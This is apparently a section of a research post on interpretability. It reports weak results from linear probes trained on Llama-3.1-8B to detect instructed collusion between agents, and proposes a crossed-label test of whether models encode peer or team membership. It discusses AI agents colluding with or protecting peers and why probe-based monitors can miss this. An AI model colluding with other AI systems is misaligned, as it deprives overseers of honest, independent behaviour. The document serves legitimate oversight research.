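Results on collusion show how badly a probe for a relation between agents can perform. In an informal experiment, researchers trained logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B's last-token activations, using 200 prompts from a benchmark associated with *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026). The prompts came in matched pairs with the same scenario, such as a medical ethics committee, but one version instructed the model to be honest and the other instructed it to collude.

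When prompts from the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66 in the nine layers tested. When the researchers held out whole scenarios, it was between 0.55 and 0.60 in seven layers and slightly above 0.60 in the other two.

The drop is uncertain because each scenario had only four prompts and the AUC varied between scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If there were 50 scenarios, the standard error of the average would be about 0.05, as large as most of the drops. But the scores were low under both methods.

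These results don't show that the model failed to represent collusion. A classifier that used only the words of the instructions clearly separated the two conditions, largely because the instructions to collude named the option to push for. The information was in the prompt, and the last token may have been the wrong place to look for it. The label also recorded what the agents were told to do rather than what they did. If some of the agents told to collude behaved like honest ones, the default expectation would not apply to them, because there would be no difference in behaviour to explain.

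Rose and colleagues describe collusion as inherently multi-agent, which may be another reason why probing one agent does poorly. This reason applies less to peer-ness, because collusion requires two agents to coordinate, whereas one model can regard another as a peer even if the other does not regard it as one.

### A test

A good test would start with a model whose behaviour is known to depend on whether its group matches another party's. The colour groups are a suitable case, provided the model answers without reasoning first, since reasoning shrank the effect.

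1. **Cross the labels.** Assign the model to each of two teams and the other party to each of the same two teams, so that all four combinations are equally common. Use many pairs of team names and many scenarios. In every prompt, include two third parties who sometimes share a team with each other but not with the model.
2. **Train a probe for the match.** Choose the token and layer on one set of prompts, then test on scenarios and team names that the probe has never seen. Compare only trials in which the model gave the same answer, so that a probe in a late layer cannot succeed by detecting the answer.
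3. **Compare it with the text alone.** Train the same kind of probe on a text encoder's output, and train a control probe on an irrelevant match, such as whether two dates in the prompt fall on the same weekday.
4. **Change the judgement.** Keep the team labels and change the other party's conduct, and check whether the probe's score and the model's behaviour change together.
5. **Steer and patch.** Add the difference of means between matching and mismatched prompts while the model answers, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Also patch whole activations between prompts.

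Step 1 includes third parties because a probe might only detect a repeated word. If the model and the other party are both in Team Blue, the word "Blue" appears twice. A probe for "same team as me" should not respond to two strangers who share a team.

Holding out names as well as scenarios prevents the probe from learning a separate rule for each colour. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) offers a precedent. It trained probes to predict the opinions of demographic groups and always tested them on a group absent from the training data. For a match, though, leaving out just one of the four combinations would be too strict. Suppose activations record s, o and s × o equally strongly, and the training data lack the case where both are −1. The probe with the widest margin then has the score

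(s + o + 2(s × o) − 1) / 3,

which is −1/3 for the missing case, so the probe gets it wrong even though the match is there to be found. Leaving out both names of a pair avoids this, because the training data still contain all four combinations for other names.

Crossing the labels also makes each team appear equally often in matching and mismatched prompts, so the labels cancel in the difference of means, leaving only what distinguishes a match. That difference is therefore a natural choice for steering, although the experiment with conflicting instructions is a reason to try other directions too.

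The text baseline needs to represent combinations of features. The surface-feature baseline of Balp-Straffon and colleagues had separate inputs for the type of conflict and for which side made which demand, but none for the two together. If a model always produces JSON rather than prose when the two conflict, it follows the developer only when the developer asks for JSON. A baseline without combined inputs cannot learn a separate preference like this for each type of conflict, so some of the probe's 17-point advantage may come from this restriction. On a crossed design, a classifier that adds up scores for words would fail for the reason given above, so beating it would prove little.

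Researchers also need to check the quality of the model's outputs after steering. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 27.6% of outputs appeared to follow the developer, but 98.3% of all outputs were repetitive loops.

The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Probe for the match | Same labels, changed judgement | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the match | No better than the control | Behaviour does not depend on the match | No effect on conformity |
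| The model encodes only the description | High AUC, similar to the text encoder's | Score stays the same when behaviour changes | Steering does no more than random directions |
| The model encodes a judgement but does not use this direction | High AUC, above the encoder's | Score follows behaviour | Steering does no more than random directions |
| The model encodes a judgement and uses this direction | High AUC, above the encoder's | Score follows behaviour | Steering raises conformity in both teams |
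| The model encodes the match, but not linearly | AUC near 0.5 | No linear score to compare | Patching whole activations changes conformity |

Conformity has to rise in both teams because a direction that represented "the other party is in Team Blue" would raise it when the model was in Team Blue and lower it when the model was in Team Green. Only a direction that represented "the other party is in the model's team" should raise it in both cases.

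Patching a whole activation can change conformity simply by copying the labels, so the last hypothesis would also need evidence that a nonlinear probe can recover the match at the same layer and token. An AUC well above 0.5 would not prove that the model had computed the match for a purpose, because a large nonlinear network may combine many pairs of labels by accident. If the probe for irrelevant weekdays did equally well, accident would be the more likely explanation.

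Other labels could combine the effects of trustworthiness and similarity to the model. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment with safety credentials, conformity was 13.9 percentage points higher when the majority had the credential, averaged over the model's own status. It was only 6.8 points higher when the model and the majority had the same status, whether credentialed or not. A probe trained on credentials without varying the two statuses independently would probably detect trustworthiness rather than similarity to the model.

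The same procedure could test whether the four senses of "peer" share a direction. Researchers would train a probe on teams and apply it unchanged to prompts about AIs and humans, seniors and equals, and former partners and strangers. If the model has a general judgement of peer-ness, the probe should score the AI, the equal and the former partner higher, and steering along the team direction should also change how often the model protects another agent. If the probe works only on teams, but new probes work on each of the other senses, the model has several separate distinctions. If the probe fails only on equal status, the result would be harder to interpret, because a direction learned from two teams need not single out the middle of three ranks.
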